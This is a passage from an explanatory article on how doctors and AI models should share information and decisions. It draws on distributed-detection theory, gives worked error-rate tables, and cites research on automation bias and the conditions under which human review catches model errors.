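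Models may also fail to adjust their confidence when they have less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that removing two-thirds of the video frames changed Gemini's confidence only modestly.

### What a model should tell the doctor

If a doctor makes the final decision, the model's own accuracy matters less than the accuracy of the doctor and model together. Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues analysed this arrangement in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (2018) using distributed detection, the theory of how several sensors should share information and reach a decision.

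The model observes $X_1$ and the doctor observes $X_2$, which might be a physical examination. The two observations are independent given whether the patient has an infection. The model computes its likelihood ratio and sends the doctor a message $U$ indicating which of $k$ ranges the ratio falls in. The doctor then applies a likelihood ratio test to $U$ and $X_2$ together. A yes-or-no message ($k = 2$) represents a black box, and a message with three or more ranges represents an interpretable model.

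The theorem is about the message's Chernoff information, the fastest rate at which the probability of error can fall as observations accumulate. Splitting a level into smaller ones increases this rate, because the doctor learns more precisely where the likelihood ratio lies. Varshney and colleagues conclude that the doctor makes fewer errors with an interpretable model than with a black box.

In the blood example, suppose the doctor has an independent test exactly as good as the model's. The final error rates would be as follows.

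| What the model tells the doctor | Chernoff information of the message | Error rate of the doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15.9% |
| Yes or no | 0.31 | 9.7% |
| Infected, clear or unsure, by Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ | 0.35 | 9.8% |
| Three levels, divided at 0.45 and 1.55 | 0.40 | 8.7% |
| The measurement itself | 0.50 | 7.9% |

A well-chosen third level removes about one error in ten. But the three messages from Chow's rule leave the doctor slightly worse off than a plain yes or no, despite their higher Chernoff information, because they offer no opinion on the 52% of patients in the middle, where even a weak one would help. The theorem's conclusion about errors therefore doesn't hold for every three-level message in a single decision. Finer detail can't hurt an ideal doctor if it subdivides the existing levels, because the doctor could ignore the subdivision. A model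 that abstains should still pass on its best guess and its probability.

Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction leaves out much of what people mean by interpretability. A black box that reports a probability also sends more than two levels, even though nobody can inspect its reasons. People can absorb only a limited number of levels. The analysis also assumes that everyone knows the true distributions, so it doesn't cover errors from limited training data or how a readable model helps a doctor notice a shift.

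They conjecture that their main conclusion survives if the doctor's evidence depends on the model's. But a doctor can easily count the same evidence twice. If the doctor's "independent" test is really the same blood result, the doctor will always agree with the model, and the error rate will be 15.9% when the doctor believes it is 9.7%.

Varshney and colleagues cite research showing that the final decision should often, but not always, go to whoever has the less noisy evidence. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people and machines can work together "provided the machine has the last word". Suppose the doctor's test is weaker, so that infected patients average 1 on it. The error rate is 15.2% if the model sends a yes or no and the doctor decides, compared with 14.0% if the doctor sends a yes or no and the model decides. That small advantage depends on the model's assumptions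 being right.

### How people use the advice

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. An ideal decision-maker who receives advice would do at least as well as the better of the two. Working together tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better.

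One reason is automation bias. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch in Cologne, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. The trial was small, and because the errors were planted, it didn't measure how often real ones occur.

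The American physicians in the sepsis experiment are a more hopeful example, because they overruled much of the AI's poor advice. They were working on cases in their own specialty, which fits the pattern in Vaccaro's review.

### When human review works

A doctor who gives advice exactly the weight it used to deserve can also be misled. In the example of the two equally good tests, this could happen if infected patients' average result on the model's test fell to 1 without anybody noticing. In the second row of the table, the model refers patients when its confidence is below 84%, which is the best limit if the doctor's errors are the only drawback of referral.

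| Arrangement | Patients the doctor examines if assumptions are right | Infections missed if assumptions are right | Infections missed if the model's signal weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 0% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Model refers doubtful patients, and the doctor decides those alone | 40% | 9.7% | 29.7% |
| Doctor decides for everyone with the model's yes or no | 100% | 9.7% | 23.4% |
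| Doctor decides alone | 100% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

When the assumptions hold, referral is as accurate as full review and requires 60% less work from doctors. When the signal weakens, full review misses fewer infections than referral does, because doctors also see the patients about whom the model is confidently wrong. But it still misses more than a doctor working without the model would, so human review only partly offsets the harm from mismatch in this case.

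Review works best when the doctor has evidence the model lacks and enough time to use it. For sepsis, Jia and colleagues proposed asking doctors to record their own choice before seeing the model's recommendation. This helps keep that evidence separate. Review adds little if the doctor sees only the model's inputs and output, or approves so many cases that disagreeing is impractical. It also does nothing for patients the model never refers, unless the hospital checks a random sample of them.

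A hospital can tell which situation it is in by measuring error rates on the same patients for its doctors alone, the model alone, and the two together. If the doctors alone do better than the combination, adding more reviewers won't fix the problem.
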